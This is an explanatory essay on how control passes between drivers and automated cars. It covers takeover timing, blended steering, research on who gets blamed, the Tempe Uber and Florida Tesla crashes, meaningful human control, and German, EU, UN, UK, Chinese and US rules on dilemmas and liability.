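
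A car that gives a slow driver less authority may also be wrong. Suppose it gives the driver 30% and holds its course because its sensors have missed a cyclist. The driver sees the cyclist and steers 10° away, but the blended command is only 3°. The driver needs a way to override the blend, such as pushing harder on the wheel, even though a startled driver might do the same by reflex. A low torque threshold makes the system easier to correct but also easier to switch off by accident. Van Dintel's instant switch required 2 newton metres, while the traded control in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator experiment, gave the driver complete authority at 0.2 newton metres.

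### Giving control back to the car

The return to automation is usually less urgent than a takeover, but it can also leave people unsure who is driving. In the 2026 experiment, the system started to regain authority once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, so the driver didn't have to press a button. But on a straight road, people may hold the wheel almost still while believing they are driving. A car that used this rule would need to announce each change of control clearly.

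As part of KARLI, a project funded by the German government, Rössger and colleagues studied how to show the return of control to the car. They tested animated icons that tell drivers to take their feet off the pedals, their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. Twenty people aged 20 to 59 interpreted the icons and then watched clips, each about 10 seconds long, of four complete designs.

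Almost everyone (95%) understood the best icon for the pedals, and more than 80% understood those for the steering wheel. No more than 40% understood either icon meant to show that drivers could look away from the road. Some thought these icons meant that they should look ahead or stay awake, and one answer was that a sensor had failed and the driver had to take over. That is the opposite of the intended message, although the icons were tested without words or sounds.

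The favourite design, which 55% ranked first, showed a single detailed icon in the centre for whatever the driver had to do next. Some participants wanted to see which steps were complete and which remained. No participant aged 50 or over ranked the favourite first, and all four designs had more critics than supporters when participants rated whether they would recommend them. Nobody drove during the study, so it shows which pictures people understood and liked, but not whether they would have let go of the wheel at the right moment.

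*Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode* proposes a shared phase between automated and manual driving because drivers may steer unsteadily after a transfer, even if they have been watching the road. This phase adds another state for the driver to understand. It needs its own symbol, since a driver who feels the wheel resist may think the car has taken over again.

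### When only two seconds remain

Most of these methods need more time than an emergency allows. In the results tabulated by Liang and colleagues, drivers took about two seconds on average to take over, even with the best pair of signals. Lu cites an experiment in which almost all drivers crashed when they had two seconds. An earlier monitoring request can still help, because the driver may already be watching and holding the wheel, but explanations and a choice of manoeuvres are useless once the emergency has begun.

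For safety, the car should apply whichever braking command is stronger, its own or the driver's, instead of blending them. In the running case, full braking slows the car to 41 km/h by the time it reaches the people. If blending gives the driver half the authority and the driver has not yet touched the pedal, the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and hits them at 77 km/h.

Haptic guidance is the most promising way to share the steering in so little time because it can start before the driver reacts. But the drivers in the 2022 experiment had more than twice as long, and in an earlier study cited in the 2022 paper, drivers avoided a sudden obstacle best when they had no control over the car. Guidance also needs a direction, so engineers would still have to decide before the drive whom it should protect.

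## Who is responsible when control changes hands?

Suppose a takeover request startles a driver, who jerks the wheel and hits a cyclist. He caused the injury, so he is causally responsible for it. He is morally responsible only if he deserves blame, and legally responsible only if a court can make him pay or punish him. A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* describes a driver who deliberately steers into a crowd to avoid a deadly obstacle. Under German law he acts illegally, but the courts would not punish him for manslaughter, because the alternative was to sacrifice himself. Legislatures also set their own liability rules, so a manufacturer may have to pay for a crash that was nobody's moral fault.

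Companies disagreed about responsibility from the first serious crashes. In February 2016, a Google self-driving car collided with a bus, and Google accepted part of the responsibility. After the fatal Autopilot crash near Williston that May, Tesla emphasised that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility", as *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* recounts. Yet both companies promised to update their software to handle similar situations better.

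### Can a user have a duty to intervene?

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin ask whether the person in an automated car can have a moral duty to watch the road and step in. They think that depends on whether stepping in works. If automated cars reduced accidents by 15% and attentive users would reduce deaths by another 15%, users would seem to be morally obliged to pay attention. But the duty would cover only dangers that they could reasonably be expected to foresee and react to in time.

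Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that many users could meet this condition once automated cars drive at least as safely as people do. A computer does not look tired or angry before it makes a mistake, so its failures are hard to predict. Users might also cause crashes by overriding a system that was about to act correctly. They would also have to stay alert for something that almost never happens. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, and an automated car would have to improve on that rate.

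Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that it is wrong to blame users for crashes if they typically cannot prevent them. When a state convicts someone of causing a death through inattention, it makes a public claim about what that person did. If the person never had a real chance to prevent the death, the claim is false and amounts to defamation. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore accept a duty to intervene only while the technology is new and human help still makes a difference.

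### A driver with two seconds

At 100 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in two seconds and needs 48 metres to stop under full braking. A driver who receives a takeover request two seconds before reaching a group of people would have to brake fully within about 0.3 seconds to avoid hitting them. The drivers tested by Gold and colleagues took more than two seconds on average to brake, by which time the car would have reached the people. Even a driver who braked after one second would hit them at about 65 km/h. Steering around the people might save them, but the driver would have no time to check the next lane.

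By Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's standard, nobody should blame this driver for failing to stop. But the car could have stopped with about seven metres to spare if it had braked instead of only sounding the request. Any blame more likely belongs to the people who decided that the car should wait for the driver, provided they knew or should have known how long drivers take to take over.

This reasoning is a better defence for a Level 3 driver than for a Level 2 driver, who should have been watching and might have seen the people before any warning. If the Level 2 driver was reading messages, he deserves blame for that. It is harder to say whether he deserves more blame than a driver who did the same on an empty road and hit nobody.

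The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that such luck does matter morally. In his example, a child runs into the road in front of a driver who is going slightly too fast. Nagel thought the driver deserved a little blame for speeding if he missed the child, and a great deal if he killed the child. He exempted drivers who were entirely without fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject his view because everyone who drives knowingly puts others at some risk, and they see no sharp line beyond which luck should suddenly count for so much.

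They apply the same reasoning to people whose automated cars crash. The unlucky user did nothing that other users don't do every day, so all users should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, possibly based on distance travelled. This would compensate victims without blaming a driver who had no chance to act. But it would not identify a designer who was at fault, so someone would still have to investigate why the car waited.

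### When driver and car both make mistakes

Awad and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the shared-control versions, either a person drove while the car monitored, or the car drove while a person monitored. In some cases, the main driver was on a safe course and the one monitoring wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the one monitoring failed to swerve away, so both made a mistake.

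When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one that made it. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | Participants in the comparison | What they read | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 points |
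| 3 | 389 | Description of a choice between hitting one pedestrian and five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 points |

The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of how much each party caused the death, while the last two measured only blame.

Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the first study, a machine that was driving received 57.2 points of blame when a human was monitoring it and 68 for the same mistake when another machine was. In the second, a machine received 59.5 points when a human was supposed to correct it and 75.6 when it drove alone.

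Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when both driver and car fail, and that governments may need to set safety standards themselves. The size of the bias is uncertain. The fourth and fifth studies used the same materials, but the gap was a quarter as large in the representative sample. A difference of 2.6 points is a weak basis for predicting verdicts, especially since jurors hear evidence for days and discuss it together.

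The scenarios also did not specify how much time the human had or whether he was paying attention. Participants may have assumed he could easily have swerved, in which case blaming him was not unreasonable.

### Blame for drivers who could hardly have reacted

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, addressed this gap by describing what the driver was doing. They recruited 250 licensed drivers and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In every scenario, a partially automated car had driven successfully for a long time, then met a situation it did not recognise and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not, and the car crashed.

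Each participant read about one of five drivers. One watched the road throughout. Two were distracted briefly, either by looking for a podcast on the car's screen or wondering what to have for dinner. Two were distracted for longer, either by reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated how aware the driver was and how able to take control, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were.

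Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware and less able to act, but they still held distracted drivers somewhat more responsible than the attentive one. Whether a driver had chosen to look at a screen or had started daydreaming made no significant difference, and neither kind of distraction shifted responsibility to the manufacturer. In the statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer.

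Many participants explained that the driver had chosen to use the system and should have known from the manual that it needed supervision. This is a reasonable argument for blaming a driver who was reading the news. It is less convincing when the driver was daydreaming, because people often daydream without noticing and are more likely to do so when their only task is to monitor a machine. Beckers and colleagues use the term "culpability gap" for the mismatch between what drivers can do and what others blame them for.

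These results have limits. Participants answered a general question about responsibility, so some may have been thinking of legal duties rather than moral blame. In the published summary, the driver absorbed in holiday plans is inattentive for "a few seconds", the same as the briefly distracted drivers. If participants read this wording, the comparison between short and long daydreams means little. Also, 201 of the 250 participants had never or rarely driven a partially automated car, and people with more experience supervising one might be more forgiving.

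### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage that followed, and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC summarises her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. This can happen by accident or by design.

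The experiments support parts of this idea. In the first two studies by Awad and colleagues, participants blamed a machine less when a human shared control, which fits Elish's comparison. In the study by Beckers and colleagues, participants held drivers responsible even when they recognised that the drivers were poorly placed to act. But when the car overrode a human who was driving safely, people mostly blamed the car. Neither experiment measured whether the driver's presence protects a manufacturer from a lawsuit or prosecution, so real cases are needed to test that part of her argument.

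### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. A column in The Observer later applied Elish's term to Vasquez's position.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019. It reconstructed what the system did before the impact:

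| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, but a built-in delay prevents hard braking |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, the car begins to slow and an alarm alerts the operator |
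| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. They had added the one-second delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its experimental system was driving. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, and by the formula used for the running case, full braking when the system recognised the danger would have removed most of that speed before impact.

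A warning 0.2 seconds before impact gives nobody a real chance to intervene. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. She had been looking down until about a second before the crash, while her phone streamed a television programme. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

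In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Under Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition, Vasquez can therefore still be held responsible, because she had a chance to see Herzberg earlier. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how the justice system divided the consequences better than it describes Vasquez's own conduct. She was at fault, but she was the only person prosecuted, although people who had weeks or months to consider the built-in delay and the supervision of operators were also at fault.

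### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that the company had allowed Autopilot to operate on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

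Tesla said it would appeal, and asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge refused in February 2026.

The jury blamed the driver more than the manufacturer, as participants did in the experiments by Awad and colleagues. But the driver's fault did not protect Tesla from punitive damages, which were larger than the total compensation. One verdict does not show how juries usually behave. McGee also chose to reach for his phone, which made his share of the blame easier to justify than it would be for a driver who received a takeover request two seconds before a crash.

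### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority, proposed that designers should preserve meaningful human control from the start rather than rely on blame after a crash, which comes too late for whoever was hit. He took the term from the debate about autonomous weapons and argued that control can be meaningful without being direct, so a person need not be steering to have it. Having hands on the wheel also does not guarantee meaningful control.

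In 2018, Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons. If the reasons for a manoeuvre change, its behaviour should change too.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

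If a car requests a takeover two seconds before a crash and holds its speed while it waits, it meets neither condition well. The people ahead are a strong reason to brake, and the car does not respond to it. There may be good reasons to steer one way or the other, but the driver has no time to work them out or act on them. The outcome also cannot be traced to the driver, because he cannot be expected to understand the scene in time. It might still be traced to an engineer who knew how long takeovers take and approved the design anyway.

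Built-in judgement can track reasons better than human takeover in an emergency. A car that brakes at once responds to the danger to the people ahead, and if it also stays in its lane, it responds to the cyclist's claim not to be hit to save those people. But it can track only reasons that its designers anticipated and its sensors can detect.

Tracing is possible but not guaranteed with built-in judgement. Someone at the manufacturer has to understand how the weights and limits work together on the road, which is harder if the software learned them from data. If one team writes the braking rules, another sets the delay and nobody considers their combined effect, the company may be legally liable even though no single person has the understanding that tracing requires.

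### Cars with two driving modes

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the tracking condition in a 2020 article about cars that can be driven manually or automatically. Traffic psychologists usually divide driving into three levels: strategic decisions such as choosing a route, tactical ones such as overtaking, and the operational work of steering and braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add the reasons behind these actions. These range from reasons close to the car's movements, such as an intention to turn left now, to more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely or a society's wish to protect cyclists.

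On this account, switching between manual and automated driving changes which reasons the car follows most directly, but does not necessarily increase meaningful control. In manual mode, the car follows the driver's immediate intentions. In automated mode, it may respond better to the driver's longer-term plans and to other people's interests. If a driver swerves by reflex towards a cyclist he has not seen, the car follows his momentary intention, but the swerve probably goes against his own wish to hurt nobody. Designers therefore have to decide whose reasons should count, and at which level (immediate intentions or longer-term plans), before they decide who should drive.

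### Is the concept too loose to design by?

An engineer could object that almost any car would satisfy these conditions if they were read generously, because every manoeuvre serves somebody's reasons and somebody in the company probably understands part of the software. The conditions do not specify how fully a car must respond to a reason, or which reason should prevail when the passenger is in a hurry and the cyclist wants more room. TU Delft researchers admitted some of this early on, in an article written after the Tempe crash. They said there was no satisfactory theory of what meaningful human control meant for automated driving, and presented their project as an attempt to develop one.

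In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation from the same university, Suryana (2026) responds by treating meaningful human control as a design principle. Suryana does not expect anyone ever to declare a system fully under such control. The dissertation translates human reasons into a form that software can use and adds a supervisory layer to an ordinary planner. This layer evaluates possible trajectories by how well they fit the reasons of the people involved, and can adjust the car's behaviour while the existing controller stays in place.

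Suryana also tested whether researchers can measure tracking and tracing. In simulator experiments, data on drivers' behaviour revealed some aspects of tracking in certain events, such as conflicts between driver and system. Tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone, since a recording of someone's hands and eyes does not show what they understood or whether they accepted responsibility. Investigators would also need to interview drivers and examine the manufacturer's design records.

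The reply partly answers the objection. Engineers can use the conditions to compare designs and reject a bad one, such as a car that detects a person 5.6 seconds ahead but alerts its operator with 0.2 seconds left, but not to decide how much a passenger's time should count against a cyclist's safety.

One proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a manufacturer that invites drivers to watch a film at Level 3 cannot also expect them to feel responsible for the road.

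## What do laws and official guidelines require?

In September 2016, a 14-member Ethics Commission began drawing up ethical guidelines for automated driving at the request of Germany's transport minister. Its members included a former constitutional judge, an auxiliary bishop, philosophers, lawyers, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. They are not law, but lawmakers in Germany and the European Union have since made some similar rules binding.

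Five of the rules bear directly on takeovers and dilemmas:

- Rule 8: Software cannot replace the judgement of a responsible driver in a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, because the decision depends on the particular situation.
- Rule 9: In an unavoidable accident, software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and must not offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
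- Rule 16: It must be clear at all times whether the person or the system is in control, and the car should keep a record of this, especially when control changes hands.
- Rule 17: Designers must make abrupt emergency handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary.
- Rule 19: In an emergency, the car must reach a safe condition without human help.

### The tension between rule 8 and rules 17 and 19

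Most dilemmas arise suddenly, so handing them to the driver would require the kind of handover that designers should avoid under rule 17, and under rule 19 the car has to cope alone. Yet if only a responsible driver can judge a dilemma, the car should presumably hand it over.

The rules are more consistent if rule 8 is read as limiting what engineers may expect of software, not as assigning control to anyone. The Ethics Commission's reason for the rule is partly legal. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find the driver not culpable. That verdict depends on the circumstances, so nobody can turn it into a general instruction for a machine in advance. A car can comply with rules 8, 17 and 19 together if it brakes towards a safe stop without comparing the people it might hit.

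In the running case, braking in the lane is also a response that engineers chose in advance, and it leaves the people ahead in danger. Rule 8 can't justify that choice, because under it no programmed answer to a dilemma is ethically beyond question. The Ethics Commission's main remedy, in rule 5, is to prevent dilemmas. Manufacturers can restrict cars to roads the cars can handle, fit better sensors and brakes, and program the cars to drive defensively. These measures make dilemmas rarer, but engineers still have to decide what the car does when one occurs.

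### Does the code return control to humans?

The mapping company HERE (2018) wrote on its blog that, under the German code, vehicles may react by themselves in emergencies, but "humans shall regain control during more morally ambiguous events". None of the code's 20 rules requires humans to take over in such events.

The claim probably comes from rule 8, which concerns the limits of programming and does not mention a handover. The discussion after the rules contradicts the claim more directly. In the discussion, the Ethics Commission says drivers should have a suitable transition period before they take over. If an emergency leaves no time for one, the vehicle should keep enough control to reach a minimal risk condition. The discussion also focuses on Levels 4 and 5, where there may be no driver to take over.

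The Ethics Commission comes closer to the claim in one passage, about a highly automated car on a hillside road. The car detects several children playing ahead and can either go over the cliff or drive towards them. A human driver could decide whether to risk his own death. If a programmer decides, the decision may be ethically correct, but someone else has still made it about the driver's life. The Commission finds this troubling for much the same reason as Millar does in the tunnel problem, and warns of a paternalistic state. But it calls only for a critical view of such a development and does not propose that the car ask the driver to take over.

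The Ethics Commission also defends drivers who choose to take over when they don't have to, even if they drive less safely than the system. It rejects the idea that safety always comes before freedom. The code therefore allows voluntary takeovers, but it does not leave morally ambiguous events for the driver to judge.

### May the software count victims?

Rule 9 seems to both prohibit and allow counting victims. The Ethics Commission's explanation depends on when the decision is made. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in a case about the Aviation Security Act that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. But when engineers program a car, they do not yet know who the victims will be. If the programming lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The Ethics Commission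 compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the overall risk of infection but harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. Suppose that in the running case there are three pedestrians ahead and one cyclist in the next lane. Someone equally likely to be any of the four has a 75% chance of being hit if the car stays in its lane and a 25% chance if it swerves, so everyone in that position should prefer the swerve. But someone who cycles every day and rarely walks along roads is far more likely to be the cyclist. A policy of swerving raises that person's risk, so the vaccination argument would no longer justify it.

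The Ethics Commission could not agree on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save, and it recommended further study. The running example is not such a case, because the cyclist is in no danger until the car swerves. The ban on offsetting victims therefore favours braking in the lane.

The status of the car's occupants is less clear. The Ethics Commission says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, but also that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. In the tunnel problem, the first principle protects the person in the car, but the second seems to protect the child.

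### Dilemma rules in German and EU law

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, covers cars with an autonomous driving function, roughly Level 4. Such cars must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system must not weigh people differently based on their personal characteristics.

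The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a similar rule for fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The 2022 text prohibits any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and the system must not prioritise the lives of people inside the vehicle over the lives of those outside. That text covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in approved facilities. The Commission has since amended the regulation, most recently in March 2026.

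This addition would rule out ethical knob settings above 0.5, which put the occupants first. Impartial or altruistic settings would still comply.

Neither law specifies what the car should do in the running case. Both prohibit choosing between people by age or gender, but the choice between braking and swerving does not depend on either. Neither expressly requires or forbids minimising the number of victims. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers should also consider how vulnerable the road users involved are. A cyclist is clearly more vulnerable than someone inside a car. It is less clear whether a car may treat a frail pedestrian as more vulnerable than a healthy one, since frailty, like age and gender, is a personal characteristic.

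The EU regulation allows almost no human takeover. A vehicle with both a manual and a fully automated mode may switch between them only at a standstill. When the system reaches the limits of its operating conditions, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and cannot hand over to a driver. An operator on board or at a remote site may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes, but only while the vehicle is stationary, and the system keeps driving. A car behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines would therefore have to stop before an operator could approve crossing them.

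### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation No. 157

At Level 3, the driver has to respond to a takeover request. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping normally require the system to wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. The system remains responsible for driving throughout this wait, so if a person appears on the road three seconds after the request, it still has to react.

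For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. A car travelling at 130 km/h that continues at that speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 524 metres to stop. For unplanned events, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects them.

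A separate rule determines when the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It applies if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent a collision. At 100 km/h, this threshold is reached when a stationary obstacle is

27.8² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 77 metres

away, or 2.8 seconds. In the running case the people are only 40 metres away, and stopping in time would take 9.6 m/s², more than the car's brakes can deliver. A car under this regulation would therefore have to begin an emergency manoeuvre at once, without waiting for the driver. If it then hit someone, it would have to issue a takeover request after the collision, unless it had already done so.

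The regulation has no general rule for dilemmas. The system must avoid any collision that it can safely avoid "without causing another one", but this does not resolve cases where every manoeuvre would hit someone. The limits on swerving described earlier protect the cyclist, but the people ahead have a firm guarantee only at lower speeds. At vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, in a test scenario with a set point of impact. At higher speeds, the manufacturer only has to give the system ways to make such a collision less likely.

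### When the driver may take over at Level 3

The system must check on the driver before and during a takeover. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also confirm that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it cannot, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request after no more than 15 seconds of warning.

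A driver who takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request gets control only if the system also confirms that he is attentive, for instance that he is looking at the road or the mirrors. Otherwise he has to steer against the system, or brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. The force needed to override the steering varies with his attentiveness, which makes it harder for a startled driver to switch the system off by accident. But the monitoring experiment in Munich showed that a person can look at the road and hold the wheel and still fail to react to a pedestrian.

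Once the system is off, no other function may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control. The one exception is that the car may gradually reduce its steering support while the driver gets used to steering again, so the regulation allows a limited form of the blended steering that researchers have tested. Automatic emergency braking and other emergency functions must stay on.

### Level 2 and the new UN rules

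Level 2 systems come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers the approval of "driver control assistance systems". The driver remains responsible throughout, so there is no ten-second transition during which the system is responsible for the driving. The system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly urgent warnings if they are not.

A broader regulation for Levels 3 and above is close to taking effect. A UN vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but this did not make them binding. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle approval six months to object. The draft, provisionally numbered 185, becomes a UN regulation unless more than a fifth of them object. That period was still running in early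 October 2026, so the regulation was not yet in force.

The forum also worked on a parallel text under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can choose to implement. Both texts require manufacturers to show, with evidence the authorities can check, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. With the controls disabled, a driver could not take over just by grabbing the wheel.

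The new rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the first kind must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safer state, called a mitigated risk condition. This is closer to the Ethics Commission's rule 19 than to its rule 8, because the car needs its own safe response whether or not anyone answers.

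Handing control to the fallback user may still be useful when the problem is understanding other people rather than reacting quickly. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers instructions from road safety agents, such as police officers directing traffic. A system with a fallback user could hand over control, while other systems could rely on remote help or let the agent drive.

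### Who is liable during a transition?

UN regulations determine which cars may be sold, but who pays or faces punishment after a crash depends on national law. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

Two versions of one crash show how national laws differ. In both, a Level 3 car on a motorway issues a takeover request. In the first, the driver does not respond, and four seconds later the car hits someone standing beside a broken-down van. In the second, the driver takes the wheel after four seconds and then hits the person.

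The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest law on criminal liability. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while an approved system is driving. The user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and this immunity lasts until the transition period after a takeover request ends. Once the user has become the driver again, he is responsible for his own driving. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that the car caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

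This arrangement gives the user a legal reason not to take over early, because a user who steps in before the transition period ends, even to help, loses the immunity. The incentive makes sense if the car handles the emergency better than a startled user would, but not if the user has seen a person the sensors missed.

German law leaves more to the courts. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must take over without undue delay when the system signals him to. The Ethics Commission described a system in which the driver or the car's keeper, usually its registered owner, ultimately bears the risk of an accident, while manufacturers are also liable for defective products. In both versions, the victim can therefore claim from the keeper without proving anyone was careless. The driver is also liable unless he can show he was not at fault. Four seconds may not be an undue delay, since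 DEKRA's test drivers needed 5.1 seconds on average just to get their hands on the wheel.

The Ethics Commission expected liability to shift from drivers towards manufacturers and operators, but it did not want manufacturers to be liable for every death. It compared collision-avoidance software to an airbag that inflates wrongly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk.

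### China's draft law and American state rules

In August 2026, China's legislature first considered a revised road traffic safety law with a separate chapter on automated vehicles. According to 法治日报, the draft would define automated driving in national law for the first time and specify who is responsible for traffic violations. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) reports that the government seems inclined to make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is engaged. That would make the carmaker liable in the first version of the crash, while liability in the second would depend on whether the system counted as switched off when the driver took the wheel.

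In China, it is already clear that drivers using Level 2 systems receive the fines and penalty points for traffic violations, even if the system ran a red light. In a case that the Supreme People's Court has made a guide for other courts, a drunk man switched on his car's Level 2 system, fitted a device to defeat its driver monitoring and fell asleep in the passenger seat. The court held that he was still the driver, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

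The manufacturer can still be liable alongside a Level 2 driver. Under an opinion that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2026, both must pay if a defect in the car and a driver's mistake together cause the harm. A lawyer on the newspaper's panel gave the example of a driver who falls asleep while the system fails to sound the alarm. A victim who sues the manufacturer must prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the accident, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A former prosecutor told the panel that, in theory, manufacturers could also be prosecuted if a driver-assistance system broke a compulsory national standard and the consequences were serious.

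The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, invited comments on the draft UN template in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). It asked whether the requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with existing American standards, how they would affect innovation, and how the template could relate to future American rules.

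State law governs most questions of liability. Florida treats an engaged automated driving system as the car's operator under its traffic laws, even if a person is on board. A 2017 Texas law made the system's owner the operator instead. Such rules determine who has broken a traffic law, but compensation also depends on state law about negligence and defective products. In the second version of the crash, a jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer, as the Miami jury did in the Tesla case.

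In any country, the outcome may depend on proving who was in control at a given moment. The EU regulation requires fully automated vehicles to record when an emergency operation starts and ends, but it allows the recorded times to be off by up to one second either way. In the running case, everything happens within about two seconds. The system must at least preserve the order of events that share a timestamp, so investigators could tell which came first.

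### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must act in an emergency | Dilemma rule | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission's rules (not binding) | The car, if there is no time to hand over | No weighing of personal features and no offsetting of victims | Manufacturer and operator of driverless systems; otherwise depends on who was in control |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e (Level 4) | The car | Human life first; no weighing of personal characteristics | Keeper, and manufacturer for defects |
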